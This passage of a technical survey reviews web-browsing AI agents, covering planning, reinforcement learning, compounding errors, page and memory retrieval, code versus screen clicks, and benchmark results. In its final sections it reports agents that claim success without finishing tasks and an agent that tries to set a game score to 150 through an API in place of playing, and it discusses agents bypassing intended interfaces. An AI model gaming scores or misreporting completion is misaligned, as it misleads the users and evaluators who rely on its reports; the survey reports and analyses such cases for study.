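| Plan in the prompt | 47.2% | 33.8% | 30.4% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 37.2% | 36.4% | 29.0% |
| One step at a time, with revision | 38.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Sub-goals given to separate workers | 53.7% | 39.5% | 37.8% |
| Several plans tried in full, best run chosen | 58.0% | 57.7% | 30.6% |

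Including a plan in the prompt changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. One reason may be that the models often did not follow it. They carried out the planned steps in order in 42% to 68% of runs, and in at most a third of runs when the plan had more than ten steps. These figures come from an automatic check that agreed only modestly with human annotators. Enforcing a plan did not always help either, as DeepSeek's model did worse with an enforced fixed plan than with none.

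Dividing the task among workers helped all three models. Trying several plans in full produced the largest gains, but this method allowed more attempts at each task, so the gains can't be attributed to planning alone. It is also poorly suited to tasks like booking a flight on a live site, where the agent might make several bookings.

Other results suggest that planning helps modestly at best. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues combined a planner, an operator that chose the actions and a verifier that checked each sub-goal against the last five screenshots. This raised the success rate on WebVoyager from 74.4% to 78.5%. In *DCAS* (2026), a command-line agent trained on plans together with their execution completed 52.8% of tasks without writing a plan and 55.8% with one. *Embo-Harness* (2026) describes a test of frontier models on robot tasks in which a separate planning call took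 extra time without improving performance.

Of these tests, the robot test used the models closest to the strongest ones of late 2026, but it did not involve web browsing. Still, the 2025 result that a separate planner could add 20 points came from a model that its developers had to train specially for the web. A model that already plans while choosing its actions has less to gain from a separate planner.

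### Learning to plan from attempts

Developers can build this ability into the model through reinforcement learning. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded runs, so it sees few examples of getting out of trouble. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, receives a reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The simplest method, REINFORCE, changes the model's parameters *θ* in proportion to

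***R* × Σₜ ∇ log π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*)**

Here *R* is the reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) is the probability that the model gives to action *aₜ* after the history *hₜ*. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in *θ* that raises this probability fastest. Training on a successful run therefore makes all its actions more likely, including any pointless clicks as well as useful steps such as going back from a wrong page, which nobody has to label as good.

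With this method, the agents in *WebGym* (2026) learned skills that carried over to websites they had not trained on. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) then raised the best earlier result on WebGym's unfamiliar tasks from 42.9% to about 45.4%. The relative gain on the hardest group of tasks was much larger, at 48%.

MolmoWeb 2, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in December 2026, is an example of how these parts work together. The first MolmoWeb learned only from demonstrations. At each step it received a screenshot, wrote a short thought and chose an action. When searching for flights, for example, it wrote that it had entered Seattle and still needed to enter Tokyo. This thought serves the same purpose as one of HTML-T5's sub-instructions, but the same model writes it and acts on it.

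According to Ai2's *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, the new version started from Alibaba's general model Qwen3.5 and went through two stages of supervised training. The training data included about 34,000 recorded runs, including tasks that an earlier agent had struggled with, tasks across several websites and harmful requests that the model should refuse. The model then attempted tasks on live websites, and a judge model scored each attempt as a success or failure.

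Live sites are slow, and some attempts take far longer than others, so Ai2 let the model learn from finished attempts while others were still running. This made each training step about three times faster. The judge also assessed each whole attempt in one call, whereas many judges need a call for every screenshot.

Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of the largest version, which has 27 billion parameters, from 64.8% to 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web. On Odysseys, a test of long tasks across several sites, the rate rose from 37.8% to 46.0%. The Online-Mind2Web gain, measured on 300 tasks, is unlikely to be chance. The Odysseys gain is less certain, since it amounts to about 16 of 200 tasks.

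These gains may not all come from better planning. The model could also have become better at clicking or at stopping at the right time, and Ai2 does not break down the improvement. It may also have learned to score well with model judges, which usually grade both tests as well.

Part of the gain may come from succeeding more consistently. The first MolmoWeb, with 8 billion parameters, completed 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in a single attempt, but 60.5% at least once in four attempts. Such an agent can sometimes complete many of the tasks it usually fails, and rewarding its successes should make them more frequent.

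### How mistakes add up

The earlier calculation for five critical interactions also works in reverse. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p* and the agent never repairs a mistake, a measured success rate *S* implies a reliability per step of

***p* = *S*^(1/*n*)**

WebAgent completed 65% of rental searches of about 20 steps, which implies a reliability of 97.9% per step. In *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of tasks, taking 81 steps on average, which implies about 99.0% per step. Its implied error rate per step is therefore about half of WebAgent's, although it completed a smaller share of its tasks. An agent with 99.0% reliability per step would complete about 82% of 20-step tasks, but it would need 99.87% to complete 90% of 81-step tasks.

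In practice, though, steps do not fail independently. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* that the failed runs of two small models were 2.5 and 2.8 times as long as successful ones, and much more repetitive. An agent that has clicked a dead button once is likely to click it again. In other runs, the agent opens the wrong page early and then takes steps that are sensible for that page. If 35% of 20-step runs fail with five bad steps each, the success rate is still 65%, but the actual per-step reliability is about 91%.

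Agents also repair mistakes, which can help as much as making fewer of them. If an agent gets 5% of steps wrong but notices and fixes four-fifths of those errors, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, it would do as well on long tasks as an agent that gets 99% of steps right the first time and fixes none of its errors.

The Odysseys average of 81 steps covers very different tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy ones and 11.0% of the hard ones, and it reached the limit of 100 steps on 39% of all tasks. In six of its 12 zero-score runs, it kept gathering information and never began the document it had to produce. In four of its seven zero-score runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed and correct plan but stopped after a few steps. When Jang and colleagues doubled the step limit, Opus 4.6 completed many more tasks, so some of its earlier failures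 were due to the limit.

Because trouble comes in stretches, an agent can reserve its most expensive reasoning for them. Wei, Ni and colleagues had a small model handle routine steps while a lightweight classifier monitored its recent output and handed control to a stronger model when the small one seemed stuck. A second classifier detected completed milestones, at which the stronger model checked that the work still matched the request. On desktop and web tasks, this approach cut costs by up to 74.6% while keeping the success rate close to the stronger model's own.

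## Retrieval: finding the relevant part of a page and the relevant past example

Web agents use retrieval for two purposes. Page retrieval picks out the few elements of the current page that matter for the next step. Example retrieval looks up past runs, routines or lessons that resemble the current task. If page retrieval drops the button the agent needs, the model cannot click it. A bad example may mislead the model even when the right button is still in view.

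### Ranking every element on the page

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, describe an agent called MindAct that does page retrieval in two stages. The pages in their benchmark contain 1,135 elements on average. Simple rules first remove elements that are invisible or carry little meaning, which leaves about 580. MindAct then takes these steps:

1. The scaffold combines the task and the actions so far into a query.
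2. A small language model with 86 million parameters reads the query together with one element's tag, text and main attributes, and the text of its parent and children. It outputs a score for how well the element fits the next step, and repeats this for every element.
3. The scaffold keeps the 50 elements with the highest scores.
4. A larger model receives them in groups of five. Each group is a multiple-choice question that also offers "none of the above".
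5. If the model chooses elements from several groups, these form new groups, until one element is left or the model has rejected them all. The larger model also writes the operation, such as a click or the text to type.

The researchers trained the small model on recorded human steps, with the element the person used as the positive example and random elements from the same page as negative examples.

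MindAct avoids having the larger model read the whole page, but it saves less reading overall than it seems to. *Towards Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) estimates that the small model processes between one and three times as many tokens as the page's HTML contains, because it rereads parent and child elements. The larger model then answers at least ten questions per step.

Such filters are usually judged by recall, which here means the share of steps on which the correct element is among the 50 kept. MindAct's recall was 88.9% for new tasks on websites from its training data, 85.3% on new websites and 85.7% in new subject areas. On the other 11% to 15% of steps, the larger model can only choose a wrong element or "none of the above". Retrying the step does not help, because the same page and history produce the same ranking.

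These misses add up over a task. The average task has 7.3 actions, so if misses are independent, the filter keeps every correct element in about 42% of tasks on familiar websites (0.889^7.3) and 31% on new ones (0.853^7.3). No larger model could complete more tasks than that, but the ones tested were far from this limit. The best one chose the right element on 55.1% of steps on familiar websites. In every 100 steps, the ranking missed the right element in about 11, and the multiple-choice rounds missed it in another 34.

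A shorter list can even help. In *Synapse*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept only the top five elements of the current page. Recall fell from 86% to 53%, yet GPT-3.5 got more steps right. The shorter list may have removed distractions, but the gain may also have come from replacing the multiple-choice rounds with a direct answer, since Deng and colleagues had noticed that GPT-3.5 chose "none of the above" too readily. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), however, reports that filtering with MindAct's ranking stage significantly lowered the performance of the agent it tested.

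### Other ways to shorten a page

The method that needs the least computation is a text-matching rule, often a regular expression (a pattern that describes a string of characters). It is fast and predictable, but a rule that searches for "max rent" will miss a box labelled "price up to". WebAgent completed more tasks on all three test sites when HTML-T5's element references replaced such rules. A model that generates references can use the context of the whole page, but it may output a reference number that belongs to the wrong element or to none.

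Another method searches by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. *LineRetriever* (2025) argues that this works poorly for navigation, where the useful element may not resemble the request. For example, a button labelled "More filters" has few words in common with "two bedrooms under $7,500", but the agent may have to click it first. LineRetriever instead uses a language model to pick which lines of the accessibility tree to keep, based on the goal and the planning context. In a related method from *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), the model only writes weighted keywords, and an ordinary program uses them to score the elements.

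The accessibility tree shortens a page without any search, but *Building Browser Agents* (2025) points out that on some pages it hides important interactions or lists them in a confusing order. A screenshot usually covers only the visible part of the page, so the agent has to scroll to see the rest.

*WebChallenger* (2026) describes a scaffold that makes it easier for an agent to recover after overlooking relevant parts of a page. The scaffold uses the DOM to divide the page into sections and gives each a short summary. The agent skims the summaries and expands only the sections that seem relevant. If it chooses the wrong section, it can still see the summary of the right one, whereas MindAct discards every element ranked outside its top 50. The scaffold also saves each website's summaries for reuse on later visits.

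### Whether models still need shorter pages

Many pages now fit in long context windows, which removes the original reason for page retrieval. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also do better with the longer text. They used 330 workplace tasks from WorkArena, a benchmark built on the business platform ServiceNow, and gave each agent at most 15 steps. The HTML version included information about the page's layout. The table gives success rates.

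| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large reasoning budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | no image input |

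The stronger models did much better with HTML, while the weaker ones did worse. The errors help explain why. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b named nonexistent elements much more often, while GPT-5.1 did so no more often than without it. Every model in the error analysis clicked on covered elements less often. The HTML specified which elements lay on top, and the researchers suspect that the stronger models used this. The gains came mostly from filtering and sorting lists and reading charts. On forms, HTML tended to make results slightly worse even for strong models.

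Formatting accounted for part of the gain, because the researchers had written the tree with indentation and the HTML with tags. When both had tags, GPT-5.1's gain fell from 17.5 to 13.3 points, and when both had indentation, Gemini's fell from 11.2 to 2.7.

For a strong model, cutting a page down to its accessibility tree can now do more harm than good. But in GPT-5.1's runs, HTML took about 57,000 input tokens per step, compared with 6,700 for the tree, and some real pages are far longer. Page retrieval still makes sense for cheap models, very long pages and tight budgets. Selecting only the relevant parts also helps with the run's history. Adding the trees from the last nine steps raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 3 points, and adding only the changes between those trees gave the same gain with about a third of the tokens.

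An agent might also choose the best view for each task. Wei and colleagues, who had found that no single view was best on every website, tested five automatic ways of choosing. None reliably did better than using one good view for every task. Their agents were weak and produced few successful runs to learn the choice from, so a stronger agent might get a different result.

### Whole runs as examples

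Even an agent that sees the right elements may not know how a website works. Zheng and colleagues' agent, Synapse, gets this knowledge from stored records of complete, successful runs. Each record gives the task, followed by alternating shortened pages and actions. On Mind2Web, the scaffold makes an embedding of the website's name, its subject area and the task description, then adds the stored runs with the closest embeddings to the model's prompt. The store holds only the benchmark's training runs and does not change during the test.

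Retrieval contributed a small part of Synapse's improvement. On familiar websites, Synapse with GPT-3.5 had a step success rate 13.2 points higher than MindAct's. Shorter pages and direct answers accounted for 7.8 of those points, showing whole runs for 4.0, and looking up similar runs for 1.4. In new subject areas, looking up similar runs added 0.2 points. The embedding distance between the new task and the closest stored runs was about twice as large there as on familiar websites.

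### Routines and lessons

A whole run contains many details that do not apply to the next task. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract shorter routines, called workflows. Each workflow has a description, such as "search for a product on Amazon", and a series of steps. Each step briefly describes the page and gives the reasoning and the action, with placeholders such as "{product-name}" replacing specific details such as "dry cat food".

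The scaffold matches workflows to tasks simply by website, keeping a separate collection for each site and putting the workflows from that collection in the prompt. When human examples are available, the model extracts workflows from them once, before the test. Otherwise the collection starts empty, and after each task the agent adds workflows from the run if a model judges that it succeeded. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name, then built on that workflow to find a place's zip code.

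With GPT-4, this achieved a 35.5% success rate on WebArena's 812 tasks, compared with 15.0% for an agent that also saw only the accessibility tree and 33.0% for an earlier agent with 14 workflows written by people. Extracting general routines may have mattered little, though, because the success rate was 35.6% when a program just removed duplicate runs and invalid steps instead.

ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons instead of routines. After each task, the model judges its own run and writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. The lessons are strategies if the run succeeded and warnings if it failed. For a new task, the scaffold finds the past task with the closest embedding and adds its lessons to the prompt. The scaffold never removes stored lessons.

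In one case, a user asked for the date of their first purchase in a shop. Without memory, the agent looked only at "Recent Orders" and gave the latest date. With a lesson in memory about checking the full order history, it found the first purchase.

Ouyang and colleagues compared all three kinds of memory on 684 WebArena tasks. They used the same matching and updating for each, so only the stored content differed.

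| Stored content | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Whole runs, as in Synapse | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Workflows | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| Lessons | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

Lessons helped all three models, while workflows gave much smaller gains than they had with GPT-4 and slightly lowered Claude's performance. Newer models may already be able to search a shop or a map, which would leave less for a workflow to add. On the shopping tasks, learning from failures as well as successes raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%, a difference of only about six tasks.

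The model judged its own shopping runs correctly only 72.7% of the time, so some strategies it labelled successful came from failed runs. But the agent's success rate hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%.

### Recorded sessions as guidance for a cheaper model

Agents can also use experience provided by people. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowserBC, which turns recordings of people browsing into written "skill cards". BrowserBC first removes stray clicks, waiting and personal details, then divides the recording into meaningful parts. A language model turns these into a card that lists when the skill applies, what to do, how to recognize progress and completion, and how to recover from common failures. For example, a card for filling in a form includes the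 instruction to find fields by their labels, not by their positions on the screen.

BrowserBC either adds a new card to its library, merges it with a similar one, or links it as a special case of a broader skill. For each task, it retrieves a few cards by similarity of meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the cards and used them in the main tests. With the cards, its success rate rose from 60.5% to 81.4% on 258 difficult WebArena tasks, and from 32.9% to 68.4% on 152 ClawBench tasks, which take place on live websites. Its average number of tool calls on the WebArena tasks fell from 31.2 to 22.7.

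Cards written by one model can also help another. On 30 WebArena tasks that only required reading, a smaller model using Sonnet's cards completed 77%, against 80% for Sonnet with the same cards, a difference of one task. Cards written by Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus helped both models only slightly. An organization could therefore use a strong model to write the cards once and a cheaper model for the daily work, though 30 tasks are too few to show that the two perform equally well.

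### When memories mislead

A memory can become outdated when a website changes. A recorded click depends on coordinates or on an element's place in the HTML, so even a small redesign can break it. Written guidance lasts longer because the agent still looks for the right label on the current page, but it can also fail. For example, a lesson to type straight into the search box doesn't work on Ishmam and Marino's modern news site, where a visitor has to click an icon first. Agents therefore must be able to ignore their memories. When Jiang and colleagues made their agent always follow the retrieved card, its success rate on the WebArena tasks fell from 81.4% to 77.5%.

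The WebArena results are weak evidence of how quickly memories become outdated, because the researchers' copies of the sites are not redesigned between tasks. ClawBench is a better test, and the large gain there suggests that written cards can remain useful after at least some of the ordinary changes on live websites. Outdated memories are a particular concern for ReasoningBank because it never deletes lessons. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that ReasoningBank's store grows quickly with experience, while a workflow store grows only with the variety of routines.

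Retrieval can also find the wrong memory, for instance when the training examples on Amazon are about buying products but the new task is to apply for a job. Retrieving more memories does not solve this. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate fell from 49.7% with lessons from one past task to 44.4% with lessons from four, possibly because the extra lessons were irrelevant or contradictory.

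Gains from memory can also depend on near-duplicate test tasks. Many WebArena tasks share a template and differ only in the details, so an agent that solves one can reuse its steps for the others. Wang and colleagues checked this with a subset of about 200 tasks, one from each template. Workflow memory still raised the success rate from 20.5% to 33.2%, but this 12.7-point gain was smaller than the 20.5-point gain on the full benchmark. Near-duplicates may not explain the whole difference, because the agent also had fewer tasks to learn from.

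Ouyang and colleagues' best evidence that ReasoningBank's lessons transfer is from Mind2Web, where step success rates were 1.2 to 4.7 points higher across new tasks, websites and subject areas. The researchers also cite results on tasks that span several websites, but there were only 29 such tasks, and each model completed only one or two more of them with ReasoningBank than without memory. A memory that exploits near-duplicate tasks is useful to someone who files the same expense report every week, but the higher success rate doesn't carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

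An agent with a memory may also use more computation than one without, since it reads extra text and sometimes makes extra model calls. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hajimiri and others in which a plain agent matched the reported gains of several memory and skill systems when given the same number of tokens. Extra computation is less likely to explain ReasoningBank's gains, since it used only about 4% more tokens per task than the agent without memory.

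## Acting: program synthesis, fixed actions and screen clicks

Most agents choose one action per model call. WebAgent wrote a short program for each step, and later systems have extended this to programs that cover many steps, that the agent saves for reuse, or that bypass the web page. Other developers have instead built models that click on screenshots as a person would.

### The same task in clicks and in code

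Suppose a user wants the prices of all the products in a shop's search results, which fill five pages. An agent that acts one step at a time notes the prices on each page and clicks "Next", except on the last page, where it notes the prices and reports the full list. This takes five model calls if each page fits into one observation, or ten if the agent sees only the visible part of the page and has to scroll once on each.

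An agent that writes code can use a loop. With the Playwright library, the program might look like this:

```
prices = []
for i in range(5):
    results = page.locator(".price")
    results.first.wait_for()
    prices += results.all_inner_texts()
    if i < 4:
        page.get_by_role("link", name="Next").click()
print(prices)
```

On each page, the program finds every element with the style name "price", waits until the first one is visible and adds all their texts to a list. The condition `if i < 4` stops it from looking for a "Next" link on the last page. The model needs one call to write the program and another to read the output and answer. It would still need only two calls for fifty pages, while the clicking agent would need fifty or a hundred and could miscopy a price each time.

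Code isn't limited to a fixed list of actions, so the agent could also sort the prices or open several browser sessions at once, as Lu and colleagues' system can.

### How programs fail

The program above relies on guesses about the shop's web pages. If a redesign changes the style name "price", the program finds nothing, waits and then stops with an error. The agent then needs another call or two to inspect the page and repair the code, but the error at least shows that something went wrong.

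Timing errors can be harder to notice. Some shops replace the results without opening a new page. Just after clicking "Next", the program finds the old prices still there, so it doesn't wait and may copy the first page twice. In a test of 176 scenarios on four web applications, *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) attributes 42% of failures to content that arrived at unpredictable times. Only about 12 scenarios failed by its lenient criterion, so 42% is about five cases.

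A program can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing. If the shop also uses the style name "price" for crossed-out old prices, the list will contain both old and current prices. Lu and colleagues found that their agent often reported success without finishing the task. Their scaffold now accepts this report only after the agent has run its final script in a fresh folder, with logs and screenshots, and judged the result a success. This check catches some mistakes, but it still relies on the agent's judgment of its own work.

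### Saving programs as tested skills

An agent can save a program that works and later call it as a single action. Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWeaver*, had GPT-4o build a library of such functions for each website before the test:

1. The model proposes a short, reusable skill, such as identifying a pill on Drugs.com from its imprint, colour and shape.
2. The agent practises the skill until a judge model rates an attempt as successful.
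3. The model turns the recorded actions into a Python function that uses Playwright.
4. The scaffold runs the function, with test inputs from the model where it needs any, and the model fixes errors.

An early version of the pill function failed because several buttons matched the name "Search". The repaired version identifies the button by its style names, which is more precise but makes the function depend on the site's current design.

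After 160 rounds of exploration per website, the functions raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%, and that of the weaker GPT-4o-mini from 9.2% to 14.1%. On 57 tasks from four live websites, which the researchers graded by hand, GPT-4o's rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, or by about nine tasks. The agent still had to choose the right function and give it the correct inputs. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, it overlooked a function that could have searched for one.

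*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Skill Induction, which learns during the test instead. When a judge model rates a run as successful, the agent turns parts of the run into functions and rewrites the run to use them. The scaffold then cuts off everything after the last function call, and the agent has to finish the task from there. In one run, the agent had searched a shop's reviews for the word "satisfied" and sent the user the answer "2". If the rewritten run had kept that message, it would have given the right answer even with a broken function. A function is added to the library only if the new run uses it and succeeds, and if every function call in the run changes the page.

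With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent completed 32.7% of WebArena tasks without skills, 36.3% with the text workflows of Agent Workflow Memory and 40.4% with skills it could call as functions. Much of this gain seems to come from testing the skills, and less from running them. On the 187 shopping tasks, the success rate with untested text skills was 32.6% or 34.8% (the paper reports both). With tested skills, it was 39.0% when the researchers rewrote them as text and 40.1% when the agent could call them as functions, a difference of two tasks.

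Functions can save many steps on longer tasks. In one example, a user who had moved house wanted to change the billing and shipping addresses in a shop. The agent without skills used up its 50 steps, the agent with text skills needed 27, and the agent with functions needed four. But a function may not work on a similar site. A sorting function from the benchmark's shop chooses from a drop-down menu, while Target's website opens a side panel. The agent usually noticed the mismatch and rarely tried the function there.

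### Using a site's own functions

SkillWeaver's model has to guess which skills might be useful, and Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *WALT* that the resulting skills are often too specific and break easily. Their system looks for functions already built into the site, such as searching, sorting and posting. To find the cheapest blue kayak on a classifieds site, its agent replaces eight or more steps with one call to a tool, giving the search term "blue kayak", the category "Boats" and the sort order "price". Where possible, the tool writes these values directly into the web address, so it doesn't depend on where the menus and buttons are. A tool can leave individual steps to the model for parts of a page that behave unpredictably.

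With GPT-5 as its planner, WALT completed 50.1% of WebArena tasks and 52.9% of VisualWebArena tasks. Many of the systems it outperformed used older models, so a comparison with the same agent without tools is more informative. On 234 classifieds tasks, tools raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 57.5% to 61.5%, a gain of nine tasks, and cut the average number of steps from 8.9 to 6.5. Tools that the researchers demonstrated by hand raised the success rate to 66.0%. Prabhu and colleagues warn that major website redesigns can still break the tools, and that CAPTCHAs can block them.

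An agent can also avoid web pages by using a site's programming interface (API). An API is a set of addresses, called endpoints, where the site accepts requests from other programs and returns plain data. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting one user's changes to a project on GitLab, a code-sharing site. The browsing agent scrolled through a long list, reached its 15-step limit and answered zero. The API agent solved the task with three lines of code that requested the list of changes, converted it and counted the entries with that user's name.

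With GPT-4o, the browsing agent completed 14.8% of WebArena tasks, the API agent 29.2%, and a hybrid that could do both 38.9%. The hybrid has an advantage because APIs rarely cover everything. In a sample of 100 tasks, half were impossible through the API alone. To delete the negative reviews of a product, for example, the hybrid agent got the product's address from the API, then opened the page and deleted the reviews there.

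This approach took a lot of human preparation. The researchers collected the documentation and, where there was none, had GPT-4o write it from the site's source code. The forum had only 18 endpoints, so they added 13 more, which raised the API agent's success rate there from 9.4% to 18.9%. They could add endpoints only because they ran their own copy of the site. Many real sites offer no suitable API, and Song and colleagues note that Amazon has none for shopping. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents discover the undocumented interfaces that sites use internally and share them with each other.

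### Do the tools help stronger models?

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) retested all three systems with the same five models on WebArena's 764 single-site tasks. GPT-4o had written SkillWeaver's functions, and GPT-5 mini had written WALT's tools. The table gives success rates without and with the tools.

| Model | SkillWeaver | WALT | Programming interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
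| GPT-5 | 39.2% → 37.4% | 52.9% → 50.9% | 36.5% → 49.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 26.0% → 27.3% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 19.3% → 38.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.0% → 13.1% | 24.4% → 28.6% | 10.1% → 22.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.8% → 30.4% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 26.2% → 42.7% |
| Mistral Large | 23.6% → 22.9% | 35.3% → 40.2% | 16.6% → 31.2% |

The programming interfaces helped every model by at least 12 points. The model-written tools mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with them. Even when GPT-5 wrote the tools itself, it gained only about one or two tasks on each of the two sites where Lou and colleagues tried this. Model-written tools therefore seem mostly to pass a strong model's knowledge to a weaker one.

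In the retest, WALT's agent did about as well without its tools as the full system had in the original paper, so much of WALT's lead over earlier systems probably came from GPT-5.

Tools also have drawbacks. The agent has to read their descriptions, and the hybrid agent had 437 tools per site on average, which greatly increased its token use. Many of SkillWeaver's functions were never used in the test because they fitted only very specific tasks. GPT-5 did better when Lou and colleagues converted SkillWeaver's functions into written instructions, which it could adapt or ignore. GPT-5 nano did not benefit in the same way, perhaps because calling a function is easier for a weak model than applying advice.

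### Coding agents with a browser

By 2026, models could write code well enough to work with a much simpler scaffold. Lu and colleagues' Webwright gives the model little more than a command line, which it can use to start browsers, take screenshots to check its work and repair its code. On the 200 long tasks of Odysseys, GPT-5.4 completed 60.1% with Webwright and 33.5% in a conventional agent.

The scaffold must account for most of this gain, but writing code is only one of the differences. Webwright also summarizes its history every 20 steps and must pass a self-check before it can stop. Jang and colleagues had found that GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped after a few steps without finishing these tasks, and the self-check may have prevented that. Step limits aren't comparable either, since one Webwright step can fill in a whole form.

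Webwright cost an average of $2.37 per task on Online-Mind2Web with GPT-5.4 and $6.09 with Claude Opus 4.7. A finished script can make later runs cheaper, and even a 9-billion-parameter model could choose and use saved scripts. But a person or program has to keep checking that the scripts still work.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with step-by-step web agents, which choose one action at a time from a fixed list, on 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted applications. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5 each completed 62.3% of the tasks, while the best step-by-step agents completed 30.3%. These coding agents and step-by-step agents used different models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both setups. On the 221 tasks without audio or video, it completed 47.5% as a coding agent and 26.2% as a step-by-step agent.

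This is good evidence that the scaffold matters, but weak evidence that writing browser scripts helps, because the coding agents operated the pages through ready-made Playwright tools. Kerboua and colleagues also note that the agents differed in how many tokens they used and how often they looked at the page.

### Clicking on screenshots

A model that clicks by coordinates needs only an image, so in principle it can use anything a person can see. This includes maps and charts that the browser draws as a single picture, with no separate elements for a program to select. Lu and colleagues favour code but expect agents to fall back on clicking, typing and scrolling wherever a site is unfamiliar or hard to script.

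The weakness of screen clicks is that the scaffold has to turn the model's coordinates into a click in the right place. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes how often this went wrong in an agent built for a competition to find information on live websites. Claude Opus 4.6 made the agent's decisions throughout.

The browser window was 1,920 pixels wide, but the service that ran the model shrank each screenshot to about 1,440 pixels before the model saw it. The model gave its coordinates for the smaller image, and the scaffold, which Han had adapted from the organizers' template, used them almost unchanged. The correct conversion is

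***x*(window) = *x*(model) × window width ÷ image width**

and likewise for the height. Here the factor is 4/3, so every click landed at three-quarters of its intended distance from the left and top edges. In one case, the model aimed at a "Movie" button about 380 pixels from the left, and the scaffold clicked at 285. On one page, the agent had missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels, and after the correction it hit them within 5.

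The corrected version completed 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8. It also contained other changes, but the share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 67% to 4%, as one would expect if the earlier version had repeatedly missed the buttons it tried to click.

Han found several other ways to lose a correct decision:

- Browsers draw some drop-down menus outside the page, so their options never appeared in the screenshot. The model clicked one such menu nine times and gave up.
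- The instructions told the model to end a text with a line break to press Enter, but the scaffold never pressed the key. This affected 22% of typing actions.
- A click inside an embedded page worked, but the scaffold reported that nothing had changed, so the model abandoned the right approach.
- In 4.9% of runs, the model added special markers of the kind that separate turns in a conversation, and the scaffold typed them into search boxes.

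Telling the agent that its action had no effect did not help by itself. When Han added such messages to ten tasks on which the agent was stuck, the agent acknowledged them, repeated the action and solved none of the tasks.

Over four submissions to the competition, WebFovea's score on 100 hidden tasks rose from 31 to 57 with the same model. The first submission already included the coordinate correction and a fix for drop-down menus, so the 26-point gain came from later changes. Some of these changes had little to do with clicking. Han estimates that about 7 of the first 10 points gained came from finishing more tasks before time ran out. Each version also had only one official run, and live sites vary. Still, a low success rate with screen clicks may be due to the scaffold as well as the model, and the same could be true of the poor results for coordinate clicks in Wei and colleagues' runs.

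### When an agent avoids the interface

When agents can write code, a web benchmark may not measure how well they use the interface. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) objects that the best models often complete tasks without using it. In a hotel-suite booking task from OSWorld-V2, a benchmark of long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the internal address that accepts bookings and sent the reservation there. Steelman Labs argues that models do this because they are bad at operating screens, and that clicking would be cheaper and more reliable if they were better at it. The company is developing a model for operating screens, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

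An early version of WebFovea could open any web address. Han's records show that 58% of its correct answers came from shortcuts such as search engines and direct requests for data.

Users care about the result, so someone who wants a hotel room is unlikely to mind whether the agent clicked a button or sent the same request directly. Song and colleagues' results also suggest that sending requests directly is often more reliable, at least for the models they tested. Steelman Labs may be right that better clicking would change this, but it offers no comparison to support the claim.

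The reply is weaker when the interface is part of what the user wants. In another OSWorld task, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but tried to set the score to 150 through the API instead. Similarly, an agent that bypasses a company's checkout form can't show whether customers can use it. Even in the hotel case, the booking page might show a cancellation fee that the agent would miss.

Shortcuts also make a success rate harder to apply to other sites. Song and colleagues' API agent completed 43.9% of tasks on GitLab, which has 988 endpoints, but only 18.9% on the forum, even with endpoints the researchers had added. An agent's score on sites with good APIs therefore doesn't reliably predict its score on sites where it has to use the pages. The organizers of Han's competition addressed this by banning shortcuts and manually reviewing the agents' code and recorded runs.

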